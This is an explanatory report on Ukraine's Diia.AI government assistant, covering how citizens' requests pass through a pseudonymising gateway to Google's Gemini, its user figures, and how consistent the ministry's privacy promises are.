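# Data protection and dependence on Google Gemini in Ukraine's Diia.AI agent

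## What is Diia.AI, and what part does Google play in it?

Diia.AI is the chat assistant in Diia, the Ukrainian government's platform for online public services. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as "I need an income certificate", and the assistant explains how to get the service or, for a few documents, has the document issued. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation ("the ministry") runs both Diia and the assistant. Gemini, a program that Google owns and runs in its cloud, interprets the request and writes the reply. The ministry therefore relies on an American company's product to answer citizens, who are likely to type in what they would tell an official, such as their name, address or tax number, or that a missile has hit their house.

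Diia (the word means "action") dates from 2019 and 2020 and consists of a web portal and a mobile app. In October 2025 Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI unit, said the portal had 6 million users a year and the app more than 22 million, in the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025). The ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026) put the total at 23 million in March 2026. In August the minister told parliament's digital committee that Diia had 24 million users, more than 70 services in the app and more than 200 on the portal, according to the committee's transcript, *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026). Digital State UA's *Diia Reaches 23 Million Users* lists 33 kinds of digital document on the platform.

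### A few terms

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to reply to written requests. It writes each reply from scratch, so Diia.AI may give different answers to the same question, as then-minister Mykhailo Fedorov explained in *Diia.AI*, an op-ed from the week of the launch.

Diia uses Gemini as a cloud model through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for organisations. The model runs on Google's computers, and Diia sends it text over a network and gets text back without ever holding a copy. Google also makes open-weight models, under the name Gemma. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights", which are the numbers set by training), so anyone with strong enough machines can run their own copy. An open-weight model on a government's own servers would keep working even if the supplier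 switched off access to its cloud models.

Personal data is information about a person who can be identified, by name or by a combination of details. Suppose a woman writes that she is Olena Kovalenko of 12 Sadova Street and needs a residence certificate for her son. If software replaces the name and address with neutral tokens, "Person 1" and "Address 1", and keeps a list of what they replaced, the text is pseudonymised, meaning that whoever holds the list can restore the original. The text is anonymous only if nobody could link it to her by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Deleting the name is often not enough, because in a small village a description such as "mother of five whose house burned down on Tuesday" can still identify her.

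### From the announcement to the app

Fedorov announced the assistant in May 2025 at DOU Day, a conference for Ukraine's software industry. He argued that chatbots had changed what people expect from software. The ministry's *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025) quotes him as concluding that "we need to transform Diia into an AI product". The example was a user who writes that a rocket has hit their house. The assistant should work out that this person needs eRestoration, the state's programme for war-damaged homes, and then handle the photographs and the application.

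The ministry promised a beta test on the portal for June, but it began on 1 September 2025. That day, Fedorov's team showed Diia.AI to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and opened it to the public with one service, the income certificate, according to *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025) on the President of Ukraine's website. The user asks for the certificate in the chat, the agent fills in the data, and the document arrives by email and in the user's account on the portal. The assistant only gave advice on everything else. The number of services it advised on is a little unclear. In October, the ministry's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) put it at more than 200, but the following March the ministry's AI chief said it was more than 150, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services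 to citizens automatically* (2026).

The ministry calls Diia.AI the world's first national AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks as well as talking about them. In a statement that UNN carried in *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*, the ministry acknowledged that Estonia, Singapore and Britain already had government assistants, but said only Ukraine's delivered services inside the chat. Zelenskyy more cautiously called it "one of the world's first".

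Phones came eight months later, on 14 May 2026, so that date marks the spread of an existing assistant and not its first build. Ovcharenko had warned that the app would be the hardest part. The portal assistant was already heading for 300,000 requests a month, twice what the team had expected, and the app had nearly four times as many users. According to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), the app version started with three services:

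- a residence certificate for an adult
- a residence certificate for a child
- the payment of traffic fines, where the assistant posts a notice of the fine in the chat and adds a payment link

The ministry still described the agent as an open beta, a public trial in which users' feedback helps correct it. In the same announcement, the ministry said that personal data does not enter the public Gemini model.

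The portal version added voice interaction in July 2026, according to the ministry's *Just say your request* (2026). Users could speak a request and hear the answer, and could ask about a registered sole proprietorship or an insurance record as well as order the income certificate. The ministry built the function with ElevenLabs, a speech-technology company, so Google is no longer the only foreign AI supplier involved. The app did not yet have voice when EconoTimes published *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) on 18 November. In an October update, the ministry had set a target of adding it by the end of the year.

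The ministry wants Diia to suggest benefits and programmes before anyone asks, based on what state registers already hold about a person, such as student status or membership of a group with special entitlements. It plans to launch the first such service also by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026). This would be a bigger change because it would alter how the system uses personal data. A proactive service would start from register data, whereas conversations now start with whatever the user chooses to type, except for notices of fines.

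At the August committee hearing, a ministry official told the deputies that the assistants in the app and on the portal are separate chats with separate architecture. The official called merging them, so that the assistant can follow a person's request from one to the other, "a big architectural task". A statement about one assistant's users or data handling may therefore not be true of the other.

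### Who does what

The ministry decides what the assistant offers and is politically responsible for it. The ministry's AI unit, the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, leads the work. A state enterprise that is also named Diia and a private software contractor, Kitsoft, work on the system for the ministry.

Google supplies the language model and the cloud platform on which it runs. At launch the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a version built for speed. The ministry's announcements of March and May 2026 mention only "Gemini Flash" and "Gemini", without a version number, so it is unclear which version citizens now use. Fedorov described the assistant as a hybrid that runs partly on the state's own machines and partly in Google's cloud, and wrote that the cloud model has no access to data from state registers. Gemini makes conversation with the assistant possible by working out what a person wants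 and picking the service that fits. The ministry calls it the assistant's "technological core".

The partnership also covers more than Diia.AI. When the ministry and Google announced it in October 2025, Fedorov said that AI tools in Mriia, the state's platform for schools, and in Diia.Osvita, its education site, would run on Gemini too. The ministry plans to move away from Gemini eventually. Ovcharenko had already said that Diia.AI would move to a national language model on state infrastructure, dev.ua reported in *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*. That model, Siaivo, is now in development.

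Two foreign aid programmes supported the work. UK DIGIT, funded by the British government and run by the Eurasia Foundation, gave expert support for the app version. EGAP is a Swiss-Ukrainian programme run by the East Europe Foundation, and its *Diia.AI on smartphones* presents the launch as part of EGAP's own work. Britain, Switzerland and Google each have a stake in the assistant's reputation, so praise for it in their announcements is not independent.

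People easily confuse Diia.AI with Diia's second AI helper, a customer support consultant that answers questions through messaging apps such as Telegram and Viber. The ministry built the consultant on ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed*. By February 2026 it had helped more than a million people and was resolving over 90% of inquiries, according to the ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026). Those figures don't cover Diia.AI, though articles on the two helpers often print their figures side by side.

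The minister has changed twice since the portal launch. Fedorov, who started the project, moved to the Ministry of Defence, and Oleksandr Borniakov was acting minister when the app version came out. Parliament then appointed Oksana Ferchuk in July 2026. Економічна правда's *Кінець епохи Мінцифри* treated her appointment as a test of whether the ministry could keep its pace without Fedorov. Members of the digital committee complained that the government had not discussed the appointment with them first, as Статус reported in *Комітет Ради вимагає від уряду пояснень щодо призначення очільниці Мінцифри* (2026). Roman Kyslyi has also replaced Danylo Tsvok as chief AI officer. Most of the public assurances about Diia.AI therefore come from people who have since left the posts they held at the time.

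### How many people use it

Almost all the published figures come from the ministry, often from remarks at conferences, and two sets from May 2026 conflict. Both come from the acting minister, Borniakov. At the ministry's own summit, he cited more than 350,000 users and around 2 million messages, as glavnoe.in.ua (2026) reported. At DOU Day, apparently a day later, he cited more than 350,000 documents and over 6 million requests, according to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. For the app, razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) gives a count from about a week after the launch, and there is another count for the first month.

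| Period | Version | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks, September 2025 | Portal | 20,000 users, 64,000 messages | The ministry |
| First month or so | Portal | Over 35,000 users, over 1,000 certificates | dev.ua |
| To March 2026 | Portal | Over 200,000 users, over 6,000 certificates | RBC-Ukraine |
| To May 2026 | Portal | Over 350,000 users, about 2 million messages | glavnoe.in.ua |
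| To May 2026 | Portal | Over 350,000 documents, over 6 million requests | dev.ua |
| First week, May 2026 | App | 1 million users | razomua.media |
| First month, to mid-June 2026 | App | 3 million users | EconoTimes |

The figure of 350,000 documents is very probably a mistake, since the other account gives 350,000 as the number of users. In the autumn of 2025 about 3% of users had obtained a certificate through the chat (1,000 out of 35,000), and in March 2026 the share was the same (6,000 out of 200,000). At that rate, 350,000 users would have obtained about 10,000 certificates by May. To reach 350,000, the portal would have had to issue more than fifty times as many certificates in about two months as in the previous six. Borniakov or the reporter seems to have given the number of users as the number of documents.

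The gap between 2 million and 6 million is harder to explain. Neither account defines its unit, so a "request" may differ from a "message". Borniakov also said that a very large part of the 6 million came from people trying to break the bot, so the higher figure might include attempts that the lower one leaves out. The 2 million figure is safer because it fits better with Ovcharenko's 300,000 requests a month, which comes to about 2.5 million over the eight and a half months before the app launch. The ministry also repeated it in a June update, according to EconoTimes.

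If the portal's share of 3 in 100 is any guide, most people used the assistant to ask questions or see what it would do, and only a few got a document. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the app. Three million users is about one in eight of everyone on Diia, which is a fast start, but the ministry has not said whether opening the chat once counts as use. It also does not publish how often the agent makes mistakes, as razomua.media pointed out, or how citizens can appeal them.

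## What happens to a citizen's request on its way to Gemini and back?

Every request to Diia.AI passes through the state's own systems before and after it goes to Google. A program called a gateway first removes the details that identify people, and Gemini receives the rest. Gemini works out which service the person wants. Diia then fetches the personal data from state registers, produces the document and shows it to the user. Gemini doesn't need the user's name because Diia already has the user's identity from the login.

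This account of the path comes from officials and contractors. *Diia.AI: the technologies behind the world's first AI assistant for public services* (2025), by the private contractor Kitsoft, gives the fullest technical description. It covers Kitsoft's own product, the portal assistant, as it stood in December 2025. The app's assistant has a separate architecture, so some steps may work differently.

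Suppose Olena Kovalenko types in the app, "I need a residence certificate for my son Danylo Kovalenko, 12 Sadova Street." The table lists the steps her request goes through. A step is "documented" if the ministry, Kitsoft or an official has publicly described it, and "inferred" if it follows from how such systems usually work.

| Step | What Diia holds | What reaches Gemini | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
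| Olena logs in and consents | Her identity | Nothing | Documented |
| The gateway replaces the name and address she typed | Her full text, and a list: Person 1 is Danylo Kovalenko, Address 1 is 12 Sadova Street | Nothing yet | Replacement documented, exact tokens inferred |
| Diia sends the request to Vertex AI | The same text and list | "I need a residence certificate for my son Person 1, Address 1" | Documented, exact wording inferred |
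| Gemini picks a service | A message from Gemini that names the child residence certificate and Person 1 | Nothing new | Documented for the portal, inferred for the app |
| Diia restores the name and checks that Danylo is Olena's son | Danylo's name and the record of his parents | Nothing | Inferred |
| Diia fetches the residence record and makes the certificate | The record and the certificate | Nothing | Documented in general terms |
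| Diia shows the reply | "The certificate for Danylo Kovalenko is ready", with the document | At most, "The certificate for Person 1 is ready" | Restoring documented, exact wording inferred |

### Login and the gateway

According to Kitsoft, the user logs in and gives consent before the assistant does anything personal, but Kitsoft does not give the wording of the consent. The login helps protect privacy because Diia can fill in the user's name and tax number without the user typing them. A user can simply write "I need an income certificate", which contains no personal details. Kitsoft's examples of what reaches the model, such as "the user wants to open a business", are similar, so the gateway has little or nothing to remove from them.

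Olena's request is harder because she typed in details about someone else, which she may not have needed to do. Parents can tick one child or all their children in the interface, according to the news aggregator ClawdBytes (2026), which is a weak source for a technical detail. If that is right, the app can take the list of children from state records, and her choice can go straight to Diia without becoming text for a language model. But the chat box accepts any text, and many parents will type the name anyway because that is how they would ask an official.

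Whatever citizens type goes through the gateway. In May 2026 Oleksandr Borniakov, then acting minister, described it as an intermediary program that encodes personal data, passes the request to the AI and decodes the reply, dev.ua reported. He said the ministry could not have launched the product without it. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, gives a clearer account in its case study of Diia.AI. Software replaces all identifying information with neutral placeholders, the model works on the request, and a secure government layer matches the response to the right person. Apolitical calls this a four-stage process but describes only these three stages, and AI helped to write the case study, according to a note at the end. The official descriptions of the gateway differ in several ways. For example, Kitsoft writes of "complete removal" of personal data and does not mention placeholders.

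When a request mentions more than one person, replacing names is more useful than deleting them. Suppose Olena writes that she needs a certificate for Danylo and already has one for Sofiia. If the gateway deletes both names, the request no longer shows which child still needs the certificate. Replacing them with tokens such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" keeps the children distinct. Each token also has to show what type of data it replaces, so that the model doesn't mistake a street for a surname, and each name has to keep the same token throughout the conversation.

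The ministry has not explained how the gateway finds the details it replaces. Developers of such software usually combine two methods. Fixed patterns catch details with a set number of digits, such as tax numbers and phone numbers. Names and addresses have no fixed form, so a second program, often a small language model on the organisation's own servers, recognises them from context. If both methods miss Danylo's name, it will probably go to Google in plain text, since no public description mentions a later check.

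When a user speaks a request on the portal, software has to turn the recording into text before the gateway can replace anything in it. The assistant then reads its answer aloud, and that answer may include the user's insurance record. The ministry says ElevenLabs provides the speech synthesis, but it does not say where that software runs or which program transcribes the user's speech. An assurance about Gemini therefore doesn't cover the whole path of a spoken request.

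### What Diia sends to Google

Olena's sentence is probably only a small part of what Diia sends to Vertex AI. A cloud model normally stores no conversation between requests, so the software using it has to send everything the model needs each time. That would usually include the developers' standing instructions, descriptions of the available services, any relevant official texts, and earlier messages from the same chat.

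The ministry has not said whether Diia sends Gemini the earlier messages. It announced in July that the portal saves the full text history so that users can return to a conversation. Diia very probably also sends Gemini some of that history, or at least a summary. If Olena's next message is "and one for my daughter", Gemini needs the earlier message to work out what "one" means.

This affects privacy because details build up over a conversation. The gateway might let through separate messages about Olena's village, her five children and a fire at her house, but these details could identify her when Diia sends them together.

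Fedorov wrote at launch that every query also passes through a guardrail, a filter for harmful or suspicious content, but he did not say whether the filter comes before or after the gateway. If the filter came first and ran on an outside company's servers, that company would receive the original text.

### How Gemini picks a service

A language model only produces text, so Diia needs a way to turn Gemini's text into actions such as opening a register or issuing a certificate. Kitsoft used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. The American AI company Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting language models to other software.

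Under MCP, a program offers the model a list of "tools", which are actions that the program can carry out. In Diia.AI, according to Kitsoft, the protocol describes which services exist, which parameters each of them needs and what result the system should return. Kitsoft has not published the entries themselves, but one for Olena's certificate might contain:

- **Name:** child residence certificate
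- **Purpose:** issues an official document showing where a child is registered as living
- **Parameters:** which child
- **Result:** the document, or the reason why the system can't issue it

Gemini receives the list together with Olena's request and compares the request with the descriptions. If one fits, Gemini returns a short structured message that names the service and sets the parameter to "Person 1". Diia's software reads the message and carries out the action. If Olena had not said which child she meant, Gemini could have returned a question for her instead.

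This division of labour limits the harm a mistake by Gemini can do. If Gemini picks the adult certificate, Olena gets the wrong document or an error. She should not get a stranger's document, as long as Diia checks her right to each record against her login and does not use Gemini's message to identify her. Kitsoft says that only the authorised user sees the personalised result, but it does not describe the check.

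The services on the other side of the connection run on Liquio, Kitsoft's low-code platform, where developers assemble services mostly from ready-made parts such as forms, register queries and signature steps. The Diia portal is built on Liquio, as are several other state services, including eBaby, the package of services for newborns. Each Liquio service has a standard description of its fields and the order of its steps, so Kitsoft could build one "service layer" that translates between MCP and Liquio instead of writing a separate connection for every service.

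Apolitical makes a similar point about Diia.Engine, which it calls the national infrastructure behind the assistant. The team launched quickly because it connected the assistant to services that were already running instead of rebuilding government systems. Neither Apolitical nor Kitsoft explains how Diia.Engine and Liquio are related.

The list of services that Gemini can order has stayed short. According to the ministry, Ovcharenko said in October 2025 that 20 services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia and that the team would begin with the ten most popular. With a short list, the model is also less likely to confuse one service with another.

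By December 2025 the portal assistant could also look up a user's business status, tax group, property, and pension and insurance records, according to Kitsoft. In September 2026 Kyslyi, the chief AI officer, wrote in a column for 24 Канал that users could now manage their credit history through Diia.AI. These lookups are harder for the design to handle than a certificate request, because the user wants to know what the record says and may want to discuss it.

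### How Diia fetches the record

Once Diia has Gemini's message, it can look up "Person 1" in its list and put Danylo's name back. It must then confirm that he is Olena's son before it gives her a document about him. The ministry has not described how Diia does this in the chat, but the state's civil registration records would be the obvious place to check.

Diia next requests the residence record from the relevant register through Trembita, the state's system for exchanging data between registers and public bodies, which Ukraine modelled on Estonia's X-Road. Vitalii Balashov, the deputy minister responsible for cybersecurity, wrote in a column for RBC-Ukraine in September 2026 that when someone makes a request in Diia, Trembita fetches the data from the register in real time. Data on a newborn, for example, come from the civil registration register. The system encrypts each request and signs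 it with the user's electronic key. Trembita connects almost 200 registers and handles more than 32 million exchanges a day.

Balashov compared the app to a cash machine, which contacts the bank and shows the balance without storing it. He wrote that Diia has no central database of citizens' personal data and that the record of what a user looked for or ordered disappears when the session ends. The comparison works well for register data but less well for the portal's chat, because the ministry saves the text history. If Olena typed Danylo's name and address there, they could stay in the saved conversation after the session ended, unless the portal stores only the version with placeholders. The ministry has not said which version it stores, where or for how long.

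The most important claim at this stage is Fedorov's statement that register data stay out of Google's cloud. *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, repeats it, as does a 2026 OECD entry. The OECD lists Ukraine's national contact point as the contributor of both entries, and their wording closely follows Fedorov's, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

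### How the reply gets its personal details

Many AI agents call the model twice. The model first picks a tool, and the software runs it. The software then sends the result back to the model, which writes the answer. If Diia.AI worked like this without a further safeguard, the second call would send the residence record to Google, even though the gateway had cleaned Olena's request before the first.

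Kitsoft describes a different arrangement, in which Gemini writes a general response and Diia adds the personal data locally. This is easy for a certificate. Gemini can write "The certificate for Person 1 is ready", and Diia can restore the name and attach the document. Diia could also skip Gemini at this point and show a fixed message.

It is harder when a user asks a question about their own data. Suppose Olena asks the portal assistant, "Have I worked long enough to get a pension?" The answer depends on a rule, which is public, and on her insurance record, which is personal. Diia could handle the question in at least three ways:

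- Gemini explains the rule, Diia shows the record beside it, and Olena compares them herself.
- Diia's own software does the comparison and puts the answer into Gemini's text.
- Diia sends Gemini the number of years without Olena's name, and Gemini does the comparison.

The first two ways keep the record inside the state's systems. The third would give the most natural conversation, but it would send pseudonymised register data to Google's cloud. Kitsoft says that the model works only with abstract requests, which fits the first two ways and rules out the third. The pressure to use the third will grow as the ministry tries to make the assistant more personal, because the agent needs to use a person's circumstances to give them much personal advice.

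### How the assistant looks up official texts

Olena might only want advice, such as whether she can get Danylo's certificate if he lives with his grandmother. Gemini's training data may be out of date or contain little about Ukrainian procedures. If so, the model may invent a plausible rule. Developers call this a hallucination.

In *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a conference talk about building Diia.AI, Ovcharenko listed unpredictable hallucinations among the team's main problems. According to the talk's summary, the team used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to counter them, in which software looks up relevant texts before the model answers. In *AI as a Product*, Denys Korovin, an AI product manager at the ministry's AI unit, also names RAG as the architecture of the portal assistant.

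The ministry has not published the details of its version, but RAG usually works like this:

1. The team collects trusted texts, such as service descriptions and official rules, and splits them into short passages.
2. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. When a question comes in, the program turns it into numbers too and finds the passages that are closest to it.
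4. The software sends those passages to the model together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

For Olena's question, the search should find the passage on who may request a child's certificate, and Gemini should then only have to put it into plain words. If the rule changes, the ministry can update the answer by replacing the passage, without retraining the model.

RAG makes invented answers less likely but doesn't rule them out. The search may return the passage about adults, or the ministry may have forgotten to update the page. Gemini may also add something that isn't in the text. The privacy risk is small by comparison, because the passages are public and the same for everyone, so Diia can send them to Google without disclosing anything about Olena. Looking up official texts is therefore quite different from fetching her records, although people might describe both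 as "the assistant checking government data".

Fedorov gave a different explanation of where the answers come from. In his launch article, he said that Google's model had been "further fine-tuned" on Diia's services and that it draws on everything it learned in training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on extra examples, which changes the numbers inside it, while RAG changes only what the model receives. A team can use both, so the accounts don't contradict each other outright. But RAG is the better-supported description, because the two people who worked on the system both emphasised it, and officials sometimes use "fine-tuned" loosely for any kind of adaptation.

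The difference affects where personal data goes. To fine-tune Gemini, the ministry would have to give Google's platform training examples. Fedorov also wrote that the team uses feedback from users to fine-tune the assistant, and the feedback form lets people explain in their own words what went wrong. If the team used real conversations or comments as training examples, citizens' words could reach Google through the training data as well as the live chat. The team could equally use the feedback to correct its texts and instructions, which would send no such examples to Google. The ministry has not said which it does.

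### What the ministry has not published

Kitsoft's article includes a picture of the request path, but the ministry does not appear to have published a full data-flow diagram showing every system that handles a request, what each one stores and who runs it. It also does not appear to have released the gateway's code or the list of services and parameters that Gemini receives. Apolitical, citing a European Commission profile of the project, reports that the ministry's AI unit says it still needs to finish the documentation before others can reuse the system.

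Some secrecy is reasonable because Ukraine is at war, and detailed plans of the gateway could help an attacker get around it. But the ministry could answer several open questions without revealing how the gateway works. It could run Olena's request through the app from a test account with an invented family, then publish the exact text sent to Vertex AI and the exact text returned. Readers could then see whether the name had been removed and whether earlier messages or any register data were sent with the request.

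## What has the ministry promised about personal data?

The ministry has promised that personal data stays in systems the state controls and that Gemini works without it. But officials have worded this promise in about a dozen ways since September 2025. Some versions mean that no personal data goes to Google, while others mean that it does, in coded form. Officials have said very little about how long anyone keeps the chats.

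### The statements side by side

When the portal assistant opened in September 2025, Fedorov promised that data from state registers would stay out of the cloud. By the end of the month the promise was broader. Its most absolute version, "no personal data is sent to Gemini", is in Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant*, an undated page on a government website with user figures from late September. A month later, in Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), an interview with two of the company's executives, Fedorov said that the system "depersonalized" citizens' data and hid it from the model.

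In February 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation said in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) that Gemini processes requests but neither stores user data nor learns from it. In July, Kyslyi gave Reuters a reason for keeping personal data away from Gemini: Ukrainians "don't control those models" (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*).

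The table puts these statements next to the others. A dash means that the speaker did not address the point.

| Date | Who | What Gemini receives | Storage and training | Where processing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Fedorov, at launch | No register data | – | Partly on state machines, partly in Google's cloud |
| Late September 2025 | Digital State UA | No personal data | – | All user information in Diia's secure perimeter |
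| Late September 2025 | Fedorov, in dev.ua | – | – | All information in Diia's perimeter |
| 9 October 2025 | The ministry | No user data "fed into" the model | – | All sensitive information in Diia's perimeter |
| 30 October 2025 | Fedorov, to Google | Depersonalised data | – | State systems combined with Vertex AI |
| December 2025 | Kitsoft | Abstract requests, after complete removal of personal data | – | Diia adds personal data locally |
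| 20 February 2026 | The ministry | Requests | The model doesn't store user data or train on it | – |
| 3 March 2026 | The ministry | Anonymised information, no "raw" personal data | – | Behind a gateway |
| 14 May 2026 | The ministry and EGAP | No personal data in the "public" or "general" model | – | Personal data only in Diia's perimeter |
| 15 May 2026 | Borniakov, in dev.ua | Encoded personal data | – | – |
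| 7 July 2026 | Kyslyi, to Marchandon and Lo Nostro | Queries without personal data | – | Google's servers in the EU |
| 15 July 2026 | The ministry | – | The portal saves the text history, and feedback helps train the assistant | – |

Kyslyi's wording in July is close to that of the previous September, although Borniakov had described encoding in between, so the wording did not get steadily weaker or stronger.

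### Removing a name and encoding it

Google sees no name whether the gateway removes Danylo's name from Olena Kovalenko's request or encodes it as "Person 1". Nobody could restore a removed name from the text that Gemini receives, but Diia can restore an encoded one from its list. The encoded text is therefore only pseudonymised, at least in Diia's hands, and the law may treat it differently from text with the name removed.

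In practice, Diia also has to protect the list for as long as it keeps it, while a system that really removed the name would have no such list.

The ministry's March statement mixes encoding with anonymisation. Its use of "raw" personal data suggests encoding, because an encoded name is no longer raw, while "anonymised" suggests that the link to the person is gone. Yet Borniakov explained two months later that the software decodes the reply, which it could only do if the link still existed.

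The exact verb in Borniakov's statement is unreliable, because the English article in dev.ua reads like a machine translation and uses both "encrypts" and "encoded". He can't have meant that Diia encrypts whole requests, since Gemini couldn't read or answer them. He also said that the model does not receive personal data "in plain text", which is a narrower claim than saying it receives none.

The ministry said in its October statement that "user data" does not go into Gemini, but every message a user types is user data in the ordinary sense. If Diia sent none of it, Gemini would have nothing to answer. The ministry must have meant either data that identifies the user or data for training.

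The ministry's statement that personal data is "not fed into the Gemini model" may mean only that nobody trains Gemini on the data, which would still allow Diia.AI to include it in requests. The ministry may have been responding to European partners and cybersecurity experts, whose main fear, dev.ua reported, was that Ukrainians' data would get inside the models and stay there forever. A model may later repeat data from its training examples to other people, whereas data in a request affects only the replies in that chat.

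### Which Gemini is the "public" one?

At the app launch on 14 May, the ministry said that personal data "does not enter the public Gemini model". This statement has the same ambiguity and adds the word "public". EGAP's English version of the announcement uses "general" instead.

"Public" and "general" probably translate the same Ukrainian word. It could be *загальнодоступна*, which means "open to everyone" and would fit "public", or *загальна*, which means "general". The English versions don't show which one the ministry used, and the difference matters. "Public" suggests the Gemini chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, while "general" suggests the standard model rather than a version adapted for Diia. Fedorov did say at launch that Google's model had been fine-tuned on Diia's services.

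With either adjective, the claim could be true even if Google received personal data. Suppose the gateway failed and Olena's full message, including her son's name and address, went to the ministry's private account on Vertex AI. The message would have reached Google's computers, but it would not have entered the public chatbot, and Google would not necessarily have trained anything on it. An official could still correctly say that her data had not entered the public Gemini model.

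The ministry added that it processes personal data only within Diia's secure perimeter. That would rule out this scenario only if the perimeter excludes Vertex AI.

### Where does the secure perimeter end?

The ministry has not published a definition of the perimeter, and officials have given different accounts of what it holds. In late September 2025, according to dev.ua, Fedorov said that it held all information. This can't be literally true if the perimeter consists only of the state's own machines, because Gemini runs on Google's machines and has to process the request there. By 9 October the ministry was promising only that "sensitive information" stayed inside, and in May 2026 it promised the same for personal data.

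In his September remark, Fedorov may have been speaking loosely and meant information that identifies people. Or the ministry may count its Vertex AI account as part of the perimeter, in which case data "inside the perimeter" could still be on Google's systems. The first reading is more likely, because Fedorov told Google in October that Diia.AI combines Gemini on Vertex AI with "our own secure on-premise systems", and he presented this combination as what hides citizens' data from the model.

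Still, the ministry said in the February announcement that moving from local services to Google's cloud had protected government data from Russian missiles and cyberattacks. It did not say which data it had moved. Some secure state systems may therefore run on computers the state doesn't own.

Kyslyi is the only official cited here who has said where Gemini handles the requests. He said Diia reaches it through servers in the European Union, so the text of the requests leaves Ukraine even if the names do not. A month earlier, he had told 24 Канал that data should remain in Ukraine, "personal data, any other", but he was arguing for building Ukrainian AI systems, not describing Diia.AI.

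The boundary may also move. On 22 May 2026, eight days after the app launch, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси* reported that the ministry was testing a setup that would move part of the AI workload to its own servers, with special processors, and leave the rest on outside clouds. The tests were meant to show how best to divide the data between them. If the ministry adopts this setup, some requests may never go to Google, and a single sentence about "the perimeter" will describe the system even less accurately.

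### What does the ministry keep?

The ministry's February promise that the model doesn't store user data gives less protection than it seems to. A cloud model normally keeps nothing between requests, so any stored copies would be in the software around it, which belongs partly to Google and partly to the ministry. Google's contract terms determine what it may keep.

The ministry itself keeps the entire text history of portal chats. Balashov described the Diia app's principle of "zero data retention" in a column about the app in general that didn't mention Diia.AI, so the column doesn't contradict this. But a user who read it might well conclude that Diia doesn't keep the chats either.

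The ministry's requests for feedback are further evidence that it keeps chats. At the portal launch, it said it would train the model on feedback, according to UNN. In July 2026, it invited portal users to like or dislike every response or send the developers a comment about it.

To learn why a user disliked an answer, a developer needs to see the question and the answer, and often the messages before them. The ministry therefore very probably keeps at least the rated exchanges and lets some staff or contractors read them. It could keep only the version with placeholders, which would be enough for most corrections, but it has not said whether it does.

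The comments are a separate risk because users may include personal details in them, for example by writing "this shows my ex-husband's address and not mine" in the feedback form. The gateway is meant to remove personal data from what is sent to Gemini, but the ministry has not said whether anything removes it from the comments sent to the developers.

Borniakov's account of the attacks on the portal assistant also suggests that someone examined the messages. A filter could have counted the attempts automatically, but he gave examples of what people had typed, which somebody must have seen. Keeping such records is reasonable, since a team can't defend a system without knowing how people attack it. But users don't know how long their messages are stored, who can read them or whether they can have them deleted.

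The promise not to train on user data and the promise to train on feedback may be compatible. The first, made in February, was about Google's model, while the ministry's requests for feedback concern the assistant as a whole. Developers can improve the assistant's texts and instructions without changing Gemini, so "train the model" may be a loose way of saying "improve the assistant". If the ministry instead fine-tuned a version of Gemini on the rated conversations, the February promise would hold only for Google's own training.

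### What are users told?

*AI Assistant on the Diia Portal* (2025), published by the European Business Association, a business group in Ukraine, reports that users were told at the launch that they did not need to give any passport, banking or personal data, and that the assistant would consult the registers itself. This is good practical advice, but it does not explain what happens if users type such data anyway. It is also unclear whether "the assistant" means Diia's software, which would fit Fedorov's promise about register data, or Gemini, which would contradict it.

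A formal privacy notice would be the natural place for precise answers. The ministry has written one for Diia.Osvita, the same portal's education site. It cites Ukraine's law on personal data protection and covers who owns and who processes the data, where the data is, what the site collects and why, which third parties receive it, and what rights users have. A similar notice for Diia.AI would have to explain Google's role.

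It is unclear whether Diia.AI has one. Kitsoft wrote that users give consent after they log in, so they presumably see some text at that point. The ministry does not quote that text in any of its statements in the table, so it is also unclear whether it names Google, lists the purposes or sets a storage period. The ministry advertises Google's involvement in most of its announcements, but users cannot learn from a press release about a partnership what Google does with their messages or how long the ministry keeps them.

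### Can all the statements be true?

The ministry's promises can all be true on a generous reading. The gateway would find every identifying detail in a user's message and replace it with a token. Diia would then send the cleaned text to the ministry's account on Vertex AI, on servers in the EU, and Google would neither keep it nor train on it. The list of tokens, the register records and the saved chats would stay on the state's machines, where the ministry's developers would read the feedback and use it to correct their own texts and instructions.

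Kitsoft's "complete removal" then means that no readable identifier is left, and Borniakov called the same step encoding because Diia can reverse it. "Anonymised" and "no personal data" are accurate from Google's side if Google can't identify Olena from the rest of the message. Fedorov's "all information" is the hardest to reconcile, since it has to mean "all identifying information". dev.ua paraphrased that remark, so he may have put it more carefully.

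This is probably close to what the ministry means, because Kitsoft, Apolitical and Borniakov describe compatible designs. But if the gateway missed Danylo's name even once, the claim that no personal data goes to Gemini would be false, while the claim that personal data does not enter the public model could still be true.

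## How reliably can personal details be removed from a chat?

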